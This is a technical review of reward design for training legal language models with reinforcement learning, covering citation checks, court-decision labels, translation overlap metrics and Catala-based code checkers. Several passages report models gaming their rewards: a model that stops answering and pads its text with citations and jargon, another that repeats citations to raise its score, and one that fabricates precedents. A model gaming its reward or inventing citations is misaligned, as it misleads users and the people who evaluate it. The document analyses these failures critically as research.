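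Another approach rewards a particular form of argument. Lawyers often present their reasoning as a syllogism, with a rule as the major premise, the facts as the minor premise, and a conclusion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SyLeR*, first retrieve one statute and three past cases for each question. An output that lacks the three-part form gets 0. Any other output gets

r = ½ sim(major premise, statute) + ½ average sim(major premise, cases) + sim(minor premise, question) + overlap(conclusion, reference answer)

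Here "sim" is a computed similarity in meaning between two texts, and "overlap" grows with the number of words and phrases they share. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with PPO on only 100 questions from the written part of the Chinese bar examination and, in a separate run, on only 100 questions that laypeople had asked on a legal advice website.

They tested each model on 500 further questions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. On the examination questions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 27.2 to 29.6 out of 100. Rewarding the conclusion alone raised it only to 27.5, so most of the gain came from rewarding the premises. Human raters gave the answers 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.41 for the best of the fine-tuned alternatives.

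The human ratings matter because shared wording is a poor guide to legal correctness. "The tenant can recover the deposit" and "The tenant cannot recover the deposit" have five of their six words in common. If the search returns the wrong statute, the first two terms of the reward are still higher when the policy relies on it.

### Training on court decisions

*LegalEvolver* (2026) used court decisions as reference answers. It trained a model with GRPO on 1,448 Chinese cases that the model had repeatedly got wrong, using a reward that combined scores for the law articles, the charge and the prison term.

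Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in *ReGal*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 12,178 judgments of the Supreme Court of India, then trained it with PPO to predict whether an appeal succeeded and explain why. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Since 53.4% of the training appeals had succeeded, a policy that always predicted success would have received an average reward of 0.53.

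The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning. All of them had already learned from worked examples, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

| System | What the score measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilaw-R1 | Accuracy on exam questions | 33.3 | 39.5 |
| LegalΔ, 14 billion parameters | Average of five legal tasks | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| SyLeR | Shared wording with reference answers, exam questions | 27.2 | 29.6 |
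| LegalEvolver | Average for law articles, charges and prison terms | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| ReGal | Shared wording with expert explanations | 50 | 19 |

ReGal's drop was smaller in another comparison, from 42 to 30. The researchers used a separate reward to train the model to summarize judgments, and its summaries also got slightly worse. The trained model's output included made-up precedents and, in one case, a statement that the court had upheld a right to privacy that was not in the judgment.

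Nigam and colleagues list eight possible causes, including a weak starting model, poorly chosen settings and a reward that could not capture legal reasoning. The reward is a plausible cause because it gave no credit for the explanation, which is the part that got worse. It also came from a trained classifier that could misjudge a verdict, although a program could have compared the verdict with the court's. The experiment cost about $100 in rented computing. The study scored the wording of the explanations, so the verdicts may even have become more accurate. The result is a warning against careless rewards, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning cannot work on court decisions.

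### Facts that judges write after deciding

A judge who writes up the facts of a case already knows the result. The judge leaves out what turned out not to matter and may describe the losing side's conduct less kindly. A policy can learn to predict the result from these signs, which will be missing when a client describes a dispute that no court has decided. Nigam and colleagues' prompts are an extreme case because they drew on the full text of the judgments, which discusses the parties' arguments as well as the facts.

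In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras and colleagues describe a program that predicted with 79% accuracy whether the court had found a violation. But its input was text from the court's own judgments, and they acknowledged that the court's account of the facts might not be neutral. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) reserves the word "forecasting" for predictions from material that existed before the decision. By that definition, much of what researchers call prediction is only sorting finished judgments by outcome.

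Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) predicted US Supreme Court decisions over almost two centuries, using only information available before each one, and got 70.2% of the outcomes right. Trainers can likewise build prompts from documents that predate a decision, such as the parties' filings or the lower court's ruling. These documents are harder to collect than judgments, and each side's filings are slanted, but lawyers have to work with the same slant.

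### Which disputes reach a judgment

The few civil disputes that reach trial are not typical of the rest. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance, she expects to end up with $75,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $105,000, so any settlement between those amounts suits them both. If she thinks her chance is 70% and he thinks it is 30%, she expects $55,000 and he expects to lose only $45,000. No payment satisfies both, and they go to trial. In general, a trial requires

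(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > total cost of trial

Priest and Klein assumed that settling costs nothing. The two sides' estimates of the outcome differ most in close cases, so clear cases settle before trial. They concluded that if both sides have equal stakes and judge their chances fairly well, plaintiffs will win about half of the trials, whatever share of all disputes they deserve to win.

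The figure of one half has not held up well. Theodore Eisenberg tested it on US federal cases in 1990 and found that success rates differed widely between types of case. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is only partial, so decided cases still carry information about the law. Even so, decided civil cases are not a random sample of disputes. Training on them gives a policy many close cases and few of the clear ones that a lawyer would tell a client to settle. Exam questions are skewed toward clear cases, because examiners prefer questions with a settled answer.

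Criminal cases are selected differently, because prosecutors choose which to bring. Chinese courts acquit well under 1% of defendants. If the only rewards are for the right statutory article, charge and prison term, a model has almost no opportunity to learn when a defendant should be acquitted.

### When the court was wrong

Some court decisions are mistakes, and higher courts correct only a few of them. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2009) followed 8,038 civil trials in large American counties, of which only 549 led to an appeal that ran to its conclusion. The appeal courts reversed 33.7% of the jury verdicts and 27.5% of the judges' decisions in those appeals, or about 2% of all the trials. The full error rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many errors the losing sides did not appeal. A rate of 2% would be excellent for training labels, far lower than that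 of the matching programs used in mathematics.

Factual mistakes in court decisions are harder to find. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. The judgment in such a case describes the defendant as guilty, so someone training a model on it could not detect the mistake from the text.

These errors don't matter if a policy is trained to predict what a court will do, because the court's decision is the right label even when the court was wrong. They do matter if the policy should learn what the law requires. Trainers should then at least remove decisions that higher courts have overturned, which would teach it incorrect law. A wrongful conviction, however, may still be a correct application of the law to the facts the court believed. Prison terms are a weaker label for either purpose, because another judge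 might have chosen a different term for the same case.

### Correct predictions for bad reasons

A reward for the verdict alone also reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) builds rubrics from judgments. It found that a model trained only on the court's final order reasoned worse and predicted fewer final orders correctly than one trained on the rubrics.

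Process rewards are the natural remedy. *JPO* (2026) divides a Chinese criminal case into four steps: extracting the facts, analysing the statutes, determining the charge and setting the sentence. Its reward depends on whether the outcome is correct, how complete the reasoning is and how consistent the steps are with each other. Even if the grader does not know what the court decided, a consistency check could catch an output that applies the article on theft and then convicts the defendant of fraud, but it would miss one that misreads the facts at the start and then reasons consistently from that error.

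To catch errors in reasoning, a grader needs a standard for each step, and the readily available sources of such standards have weaknesses. *JPO* uses another language model to write the example reasoning its policy first learns from. The reasons in a judgment are more authoritative than a model's, but a judge writes them to justify a decision and may leave out a sound argument for the losing side, so a policy that made that argument would get no credit for it.

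## Rewards that count legal features or check citations

A program can count the citations in a memorandum without checking whether the conclusion is right. Rewards based on such counts take the least work to set up for legal text, because nobody has to prepare a reference answer. A program can also look up the citations in a database, which takes more resources but is harder for a model to exploit.

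### Paying for citations, jargon and length

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on a reward that ignored correctness altogether. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 16 yes/no tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. The questions concerned matters such as jurisdiction, evidence and contract clauses, and the prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". GRPO ran for 476 steps with eight outputs per prompt and this reward:

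R = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each term is the number of standard deviations the output falls above or below the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The untrained model averaged about 108 words, and extra length stopped raising the reward at about 308, so one standard deviation was roughly 67 words.

| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
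|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Outputs with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per output | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed to 7.2% because the model stopped answering most questions. It answered 10.9% of them and got 65.7% of those right. One question was about a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if a court strikes out one part. Before training, the model replied "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about severability and never answered. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and on nine of them it fell to zero.

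### Does it pay to withhold the answer?

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the optimal response to such a reward. They assume that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and as much jargon, with or without an answer, so leaving the answer out doesn't lower the reward. But a bare "Answer: Yes" receives about −1.1, compared with about 1.0 for the average output in the second half of training. A policy that never answers therefore does at least as well as any policy whose outputs have the same features on average, and better than one that sometimes replies in two words.

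The proof is weaker than it sounds, because a policy that writes a long text and then adds "Answer: Yes" earns the same reward as one that leaves the answer out. The model therefore had no incentive to keep answering, but the proof does not explain why it stopped.

The most likely explanation is that outputs were limited to 256 tokens in both training and testing. They averaged 136 tokens near the start of training, about 250 in its second half, and exactly 256 at the end. The reward kept rising with word count beyond what would fit in the limit, and the answer had to come last, so many outputs were probably cut off before they reached it. Stopping ten words early to leave space would have lowered the reward by only about 0.045 (0.3 × 10/67). But GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so even that loss could matter.

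Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to prefer not answering or the limit cut off its answers. Either would be reward hacking, and testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which happened.

It is also unclear whether the model could still reason about law as well as before. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the 50% expected from coin-tossing. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right. The experiment consisted of a single training run.

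Sahoo and Shenk designed this reward to fail, and no sensible developer would use it alone. But the same features might influence ordinary training if graders prefer answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a preference model only on the surface features of citations. In 86% of comparisons, it gave the higher score to the output of models that had gone through post-training (the training stages after next-word prediction), because they cited more. Asking for citations also made post-trained models fabricate many more of them, including in answers about US case law.

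Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A model that simply follows an instruction to cite sources would behave the same way. The study had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but this did not happen. To show that rewards cause the fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the results.

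### Proposed repairs

Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a term for correctness. With any positive weight on this term, adding a correct answer to a text would raise its score. But a correct answer alone would outscore a long essay only if the weight exceeded about 2, the gap between their scores. This fix also needs reference answers, and a reward without them was attractive because it was cheap.

They also suggest a penalty of at least 0.5 for leaving out the answer, which can be applied without a reference answer. The prompt should ask for the answer first, and the reward should stop increasing with length before the output reaches the token limit. These changes would probably make the policy give answers again, but it could do so by guessing.

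Their last proposal is to count only citations that a case-law database confirms. How much this helps depends on what "confirms" means.

### Four levels of citation check

American lawyers cite a case by its name and its place in a reporter, a series of volumes that prints court decisions. In *Bowers v. Hardwick*, 478 U.S. 186 (1986), the decision starts on page 186 of volume 478 of the United States Reports. The Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy in that case and overruled the decision in *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003. The output of Sahoo and Shenk's trained model contained a similar name, "Bowers v. Hardy". The table shows how bad citations based on this case could pass each check:

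| Check | Who or what can do it | A bad citation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well-formed? | A program that matches patterns | "Bowers v. Hardy, 478 U.S. 186 (1986)", which has the wrong name |
| Does it exist? | A program with a database | *Bowers v. Hardwick*, cited as recognising a right that the court refused to recognise |
| Does it support the proposition? | A lawyer or, less reliably, a model grader | *Bowers v. Hardwick*, cited correctly for what it held but overruled since |
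| Is it still good law? | A program can look up what legal editors have recorded | A valid decision from another state, cited when a binding one was available |

Sahoo and Shenk's program counts a citation as well-formed if it names a known reporter and has a plausible volume, page and year. For a bare case name, it requires only that each party's name have at least three letters. The program extracted 12 such names from the trained model's outputs on the smaller test set, and all 12 passed. It can also reject real citations, because it allows no volume above 600, while the second series of the Federal Reporter runs to volume 999.

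**Exists.** A lookup has to compare the name with the number, since both may be real but belong to different cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Databases also have gaps. In Liu and colleagues' test set, a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, found nothing for 132 correct citations. Given search tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash misclassified 65.9% of these as fabricated, and GPT-5 misclassified 25.0%. A reward based on the lookup alone would reject all 132, pushing a policy toward well-known cases even when an obscure one fits better.

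Statutes are easier to look up because a code is a closed list. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI systems, gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of a Civil Code that has only 1,260 articles. A lookup catches that error, but not the claim that Article 1062 governs a couple's joint debts, when it governs their joint property.

Checking whether a citation supports a proposition requires reading the source. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered some real citations from US court opinions and briefs, then asked 14 configurations of language models whether each cited text supported the claim. They detected 93–100% of the altered citations that led to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 37–61% in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. One altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted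 it as support for a rule about reading statements in context and quoted a sentence that is not on the page.

A stricter prompt helped the models catch more wrong pages, but they also rejected more good citations. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught rose from 59% to 78%, and the share of good citations it rejected rose from 12% to 36%. A reward based on the stricter prompt would penalise those good citations.

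A wrong page number in a citation is hard to detect but often a minor error, since the case may support the claim a few pages away. Misstating what a case decided is more serious, and models seem better at noticing it. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 with search tools found 83% of these misstatements but only 53% of wrong page numbers.

A program can do one part of this check, searching for quotations. Verma found that GPT-5 missed many altered citations that came with a quotation. In 92% of these, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so a text search would have caught them. But the search requires opinions with page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' systems retrieved lacked page numbers or any usable text.

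Commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite help show whether a decision is still good law by recording how later courts have treated it. According to Liu and colleagues, CourtListener lacks this information. Even with a subscription, a program can easily misjudge a citation. A court may overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest intact, so a warning about the case does not establish whether the cited point is still valid. A brief may also properly cite *Bowers* to explain what *Lawrence* changed, and a program that penalised every mention of an overruled case would mark that as an error.

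### Training on a check for real statutes

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tried a method similar to Sahoo and Shenk's last repair. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on worked Chinese cases. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for the share of its cited statutes that were real. For each citation, a program found the closest match in a database and checked the statute's name, number and quoted wording against it.

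| | Before | GRPO, reward always on | Reward withdrawn when it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that are real | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the share of real citations rose steeply, but the model hardly got better at choosing the right law. It had learned to repeat citations, which can raise the score. An answer with one real and one invented citation scores 0.5, but if it mentions the real one nine times it scores 0.9. On average, the model began with about 1.5 invented citations per answer. If that number had stayed the same while total citations per answer rose to 12.46, the share of real citations would have reached roughly 0.88, so repetition could account for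 most of the increase.

Sahoo and Shenk's version would be even easier to exploit, because it counts confirmed citations and every repetition would add to the total. Counting each source once would remove the incentive to repeat citations, but a policy could still pad its answer with real but irrelevant statutes.

Hu and colleagues instead limited how long the reward applied. Their software regularly tested the model on separate questions. When four tests passed without a new best score, it switched the reward off and restored the version of the model that had scored best. In the main experiment, they did this with six additional rewards, one after another, for properties such as citation format and formal style. The model averaged 0.779 on a set of Chinese legal tasks, slightly more than the 0.768 it averaged with only the rewards for correct answers. Keeping all six additional rewards on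 throughout did not help, as the model then averaged 0.767.

### Paying for the right citations in Thai law

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, paid for citing the relevant law, which is a stricter standard than citing real law. Their training questions came from 35 Thai financial laws, and the data recorded which sections answered each question. The prompt supplied up to ten sections, some relevant and some not. The reward was

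R = format + grounding + citation F1 + answer quality

An output in the required format got 1 point, plus 0.5 if it cited only sections from the prompt. If it broke the format or cited anything else, the whole reward was 0. F1 combines precision P, the share of cited sections that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant sections that the output cites:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose two of the ten sections are relevant. Citing only one of the relevant sections gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Citing all ten gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33, so padding an answer with irrelevant citations lowers its score.

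The researchers compared two methods of measuring answer quality. The first used a small model to measure how close the answer's meaning was to that of a reference answer. The second used a 72-billion-parameter model to grade how much of the reference the answer covered and whether it contradicted the reference. The table shows the results for OpenThaiGPT1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on Thai text. "Coverage" is GPT-4o's score for how much of the reference answer an output contained.

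| Training | Citation F1, financial laws | Coverage, financial laws | Citation F1, tax rulings | Coverage, tax rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.185 | 0.337 |
| Imitation of worked answers | 0.561 | 0.593 | 0.104 | 0.327 |
| GRPO, citation terms only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| GRPO, citations and similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| GRPO, citations and model grader | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.209 | 0.367 |

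On questions like those in training, the citation rewards alone greatly improved the citations, while the answers got slightly worse. Adding a reward for the answer improved both. Another model, Typhoon2, made the largest gain in citations, from 0.360 to 0.683.

The tax rulings were a harder test, with longer answers and usually several relevant sections. The search program found so few of those sections that a perfect model could have reached an F1 of only 0.481. Gains were small and uneven. Qwen2.5, which had no extra training in Thai, got worse at citing the right sections. Its score fell from 0.211 to 0.168 with the model grader and to 0.156 with similarity.

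One tax question illustrates a weakness of the similarity score. A state agency had signed an agreement to fund research and wanted to know whether it was exempt from stamp duty. The correct analysis first classifies the agreement as a contract for work, which makes it taxable, and then finds that the agency's commercial activities rule out an exemption. The model trained with the grader followed both steps. The model trained on similarity skipped the classification and treated state agencies as exempt. Both models failed a related question in which the agreement was called a "memorandum of understanding".

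Training took 264 hours of GPU time (about $216) with the model grader and 104 hours (about $85) with similarity. Either sum would buy little of a lawyer's time, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues emphasise the saving. The data is the expensive part, because someone has to establish which sections answer each question. This is feasible for statutes divided into numbered sections. In a memorandum on case law, however, lawyers may reasonably cite different precedents for the same point, and an F1 score would penalise any missing from the reference.

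### Matching a reference translation

Legal translation seems better suited to comparison with a reference answer, since a professional translation covers the whole output and not just its conclusion. In *Cold Starts and Hard Cases*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to translate Indian legal texts from English into Hindi. The model first imitated 43,181 easier sentence pairs, then underwent reinforcement learning on 6,819 harder ones, with rewards from three standard measures of overlap with the reference. BLEU measures how many of the translation's words and short phrases occur in the reference. The version of ROUGE used here also considers how much of the reference the translation reproduces. The third measure, chrF++, compares sequences of characters as well as words, so it gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending.

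| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.440 | 0.618 | 0.702 |
| BLEU | 0.501 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| ROUGE | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.720 |
| chrF++ | 0.492 | 0.654 | 0.742 |
| All three | 0.495 | 0.654 | 0.741 |

Every reward improved every score. BLEU worked best, and the model trained on it had a higher ROUGE-L score than the one trained on ROUGE. But the tests used the same kinds of measure as the rewards, so the table mainly shows that training improved the kinds of scores it rewarded.

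The competition for which the researchers built the system also used other measures. Among seven teams, theirs came first on chrF++ and on BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact wording. It came second on BLEU but only fifth on METEOR, which can give credit for synonyms. The teams' systems differed in many ways, so the reward may not be the cause of these rankings.

Overlap does not measure a word's legal effect, as the example of the tenant who can or cannot recover the deposit shows. The training sentences averaged about 30 words. A translation that matches a 30-word reference except for one replaced word in the middle has a BLEU score of about 0.91. The score is the same whether the replacement is a harmless synonym or changes "shall" to "may", which makes a duty optional. An accurate translation with a different word order could score far lower than either.

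A program could separately check numbers, dates and negations against the source, which would catch some of the dangerous errors. The competition reported only overall scores and the researchers could not compare individual translations, so it is unknown how often the trained model made such errors.

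## Translating law into code so that a program can check it

Writing "may" instead of "shall" in a Hindi translation of a statute barely lowers a score based on its wording, but the same mistake in a translation into code can change the program's output, and a test can expose it. Heydari and Leowald propose training language models on such tests, an idea they adapted from mathematics, where models already learn from the verdicts of proof checkers. A language model would translate legal text into a formal language, a checking program would accept or reject the translation, and the verdict would become the reward.

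### Rules and exceptions in Catala

The formal language would extend Catala, a programming language for law that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in *Catala* (2021). Statutes tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, often several sections later. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer has to merge the rule and its exceptions into one chain of conditions, which a lawyer can't easily compare with the statute. Catala keeps them separate, so the code can follow the legal text.

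Suppose a museum charges its members €10 for a tour, but student members pay €5 and so do members over 65. Catala would give these results:

| Visitor | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Member aged 40 | The general rule | €10 |
| Student member aged 20 | One exception | €5 |
| Student member aged 70 | Two exceptions | Conflict |
| Non-member | Nothing | Empty |

The 70-year-old student would pay €5 under either exception. But *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a tool for testing Catala programs, specifies that two exceptions conflict even if they lead to the same result, so the programmer has to decide how to combine them.

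Heydari and Leowald treat a conflict as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and an empty result as a sign that it has a gap. A careless translation can also produce either one. Their checker can require a program to be free of conflicts. If training rewarded passing that check, a policy could raise its reward by arbitrarily picking one exception where the statute itself is ambiguous.

### From verdict to reward

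The checker would first type-check the program, which means making sure that it applies each operation to the right kind of object and never, for example, adds a date to a sum of money. The checker would then look for conflicts and gaps, and use a solver to test general properties, such as that a tax is never negative. The solver searches for an input that would make the tax negative, and if it proves that there is none, the property holds for every taxpayer. Finally, the checker would run the program on worked examples from legal commentaries.

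The proposed reward gives a program full marks if it type-checks and passes the tests, partial credit if it type-checks but fails them, and zero otherwise. GRPO would then compare several translations of the same provision. Where the results for a provision were mixed, lawyers would correct translations of it, and their corrections would provide more examples and tests for the next round.

Partial credit helps early in training, when hardly any translation passes the tests. But if one of eight translations type-checks and none passes the tests, GRPO reinforces the one that type-checks as strongly as it would a perfect translation among seven failures, however small the partial credit is.

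*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used a similar reward outside law, for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model's reward rose quickly, but the paper cautions that this need not mean progress on the original tasks, because programs could earn partial credit without passing verification.

### A deadline, step by step

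Heydari and Leowald's simplest example is the calculation of deadlines under the German Civil Code. Suppose a contract lets a buyer withdraw within one month of receiving the goods. In words, the rules are:

- If an event starts the period, it ends on the day of the next month that has the same number as the day of the event.
- If the period starts at the beginning of a named day, it ends one day earlier than that.
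- If the next month is too short to have such a day, the period ends on the month's last day.
- If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the buyer has until the next working day.

In simplified code, they become:

```
last_day = event_day + 1 month   (rounded down in a short month)
   exception, if the period starts at the beginning of a named day:
      last_day = named_day + 1 month - 1 day

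deadline = last_day
   exception, if last_day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday:
      deadline = next working day
```

The goods arrive on Monday, 12 October 2026. Their arrival is an event, so the first exception does not apply and the last day is 12 November. That is an ordinary Thursday, so the second exception does not apply either, and the deadline is 12 November.

Heydari and Leowald's own summary of the law shows how easily a translation can go wrong. It has the period end on "the day corresponding to the day preceding the trigger". If the trigger is the arrival of the goods, the buyer loses a day. A model that took the summary literally might write the first line as

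last_day = (event_day − 1 day) + 1 month

The program would then give 11 November. It would still type-check and have the right exceptions. For this example, Heydari and Leowald want the checker to prove that the deadline never falls before the trigger or before the unadjusted last day. The faulty program has both properties. Only a worked example could expose the error, and not every example would:

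| Goods arrive | Correct deadline | Deadline from the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12 October | Thursday, 12 November | Wednesday, 11 November |
| Thursday, 8 October | Monday, 9 November | Monday, 9 November |
| Monday, 31 August | Wednesday, 30 September | Wednesday, 30 September |

In the second row, the correct program's last day falls on a Sunday and the faulty program's on a Saturday, so both move to Monday. In the third row, both programs return the 30th because September has no 31st. A trainer who wrote one test for weekends and one for short months would accept the faulty program.

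Heydari and Leowald also sketch a more detailed reward, with weights of 0.1 for type-checking, 0.2 for the search for conflicts and gaps, 0.4 for the tests, 0.2 for properties proved by the solver and 0.1 for matching the statute's structure. If those two tests were the only ones, the faulty program would receive the full reward of 1.0.

### What the checker can settle

| Question | What settles it | Answer for the faulty program |
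|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | The checker | Yes |
| Does the conclusion follow from the code and the facts? | The checker | Yes, it follows that the deadline is 11 November |
| Does the code match the law? | Someone who understands the statute | No |

The checker also takes the facts as given. If a neighbour accepted the parcel on 12 October and the buyer got it two days later, someone has to decide when the buyer "received" it.

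Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the code may encode the wrong rule, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. Lawyers can check the code against the statute paragraph by paragraph. Software such as CUTECat can generate test inputs that reach every branch of a program, which helps find conflicts and gaps, but somebody still has to supply the correct deadline for each input. The training procedure would translate the code back into ordinary language and compare it with the source. This might reveal the missing day, but a program with fixed rules can't reliably determine whether two legal texts mean the same thing.

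They nevertheless overstate their case when they call the checker's verdict a perfect reward signal and say a policy cannot game it because it rewards only what the checker can certify. The checker certifies properties and test results, but a wrong rule can satisfy both, so training would reinforce any error that the tests miss.

### How accurate the translations are

As evidence that models can translate law into code, Heydari and Leowald cite a result from *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid code for 88.8% of 89 French tax and benefit provisions. The model received 16 examples in its prompt, along with definitions that people had already written in the programming language Catala. Without the examples, the rate was 2.2%. The best smaller models, fine-tuned on 416 translated provisions,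 reached 93.3%.

These figures answer only part of the first question in the table, because valid syntax means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. The researchers had too few tests to check what the programs computed, so they measured how similar the programs were to reference translations. One faulty output omitted an exception, and others contained dates that weren't in the provision. Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that the code could help people who translate law by hand but isn't ready to use as it stands.

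*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tax programs written by language models computed the right values. The models turned US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each computed cell. Software ran the code on sample tax returns and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value. The researchers tested the code before and after these repairs on other returns, written by accountants. For the 2025 tax year, code from OpenAI's GPT-6 got 95% of the accountants' returns completely right before repairs and 100% after. Code from Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 52.5% to 85%.

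Han and colleagues contrast the 100% with the 66% that GPT-6 achieved when it filled in returns directly, using web search. The two figures may not be comparable, because the published percentages are multiples of 2 without code and of 2.5 with code, which suggests samples of 50 and 40 returns.

Code with a perfect score on the returns could still be wrong for some taxpayers, because the returns ran only about 73% of its branches. For a stricter check, the researchers took 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's code and tried to prove that each would always give the same result as a reference program. They succeeded for 43. The model had made errors in six of the other seven. In the last, the reference program was wrong, because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

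Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes, because the tax authority has already turned the law into instructions for ordinary people. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models worked from the rules themselves and wrote programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules. OpenAI's o3 did best on 35 tax calculations chosen for their difficulty, scoring 44.4%. Newer models would probably do better. Writing code did not always help. On a set of hard yes/no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 when it answered directly and at most 43.9 when it wrote a program.

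Results for contracts are similarly mixed. Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment by Kant and colleagues (2025) on what a contract covers. Models guided in formalizing the contract did better than models given an ordinary prompt, but models that formalized it without guidance often did worse.

### Right answers from faulty programs

Dou and colleagues also released a reference program for every task, and kept a program only if it ran and gave the expected answer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that some of these programs misapply the law. In one case, a taxpayer supports her father. The statute grants an exemption of $2,000 for the taxpayer and another for each dependent, so the total is $4,000. The program omits the taxpayer's own exemption and counts her father's twice, which also makes $4,000. A reward for the final answer would reinforce both mistakes,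 although the program would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependents or with two.

Errors in a reference program can also penalise correct answers. In another collection of tax problems, the program ignored an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative number. When Xiao and Cai corrected the error, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed.

More tests would expose many such errors, but whoever writes the tests has to understand the law correctly. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examined how much this matters for Korean rules that give benefits to small and medium-sized enterprises. Listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program for the rules and had language models write their own. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with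 Bae's in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%.

Bae's own program agreed with the companies' statements 89.1% of the time, so the model had closely matched one person's reading of the law, including its possible errors. Companies can also misunderstand the law, so their statements are an imperfect standard. Much of the disagreement probably came from ownership rules that Bae's program left out and from earlier events missing from the data. But a trainer who tested the model only against Bae's program would have seen almost none of this disagreement.

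### Training so far

Heydari and Leowald offer a theoretical design without experimental results, and nobody appears to have trained a model on their reward. Dou and colleagues came closest, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write Prolog programs from legal rules and case facts. The programs improved, but the gains in correct answers were limited, and they conclude that current reinforcement learning methods still fail to solve these tasks reliably. Their result comes from one fairly old model and a different formal language, so it is weak evidence of how well Heydari and Leowald's full procedure would work.

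### What remains for judgment

Heydari and Leowald promise less for questions with open texture. The checker would guarantee that an argument contains every required step and that each conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are right.

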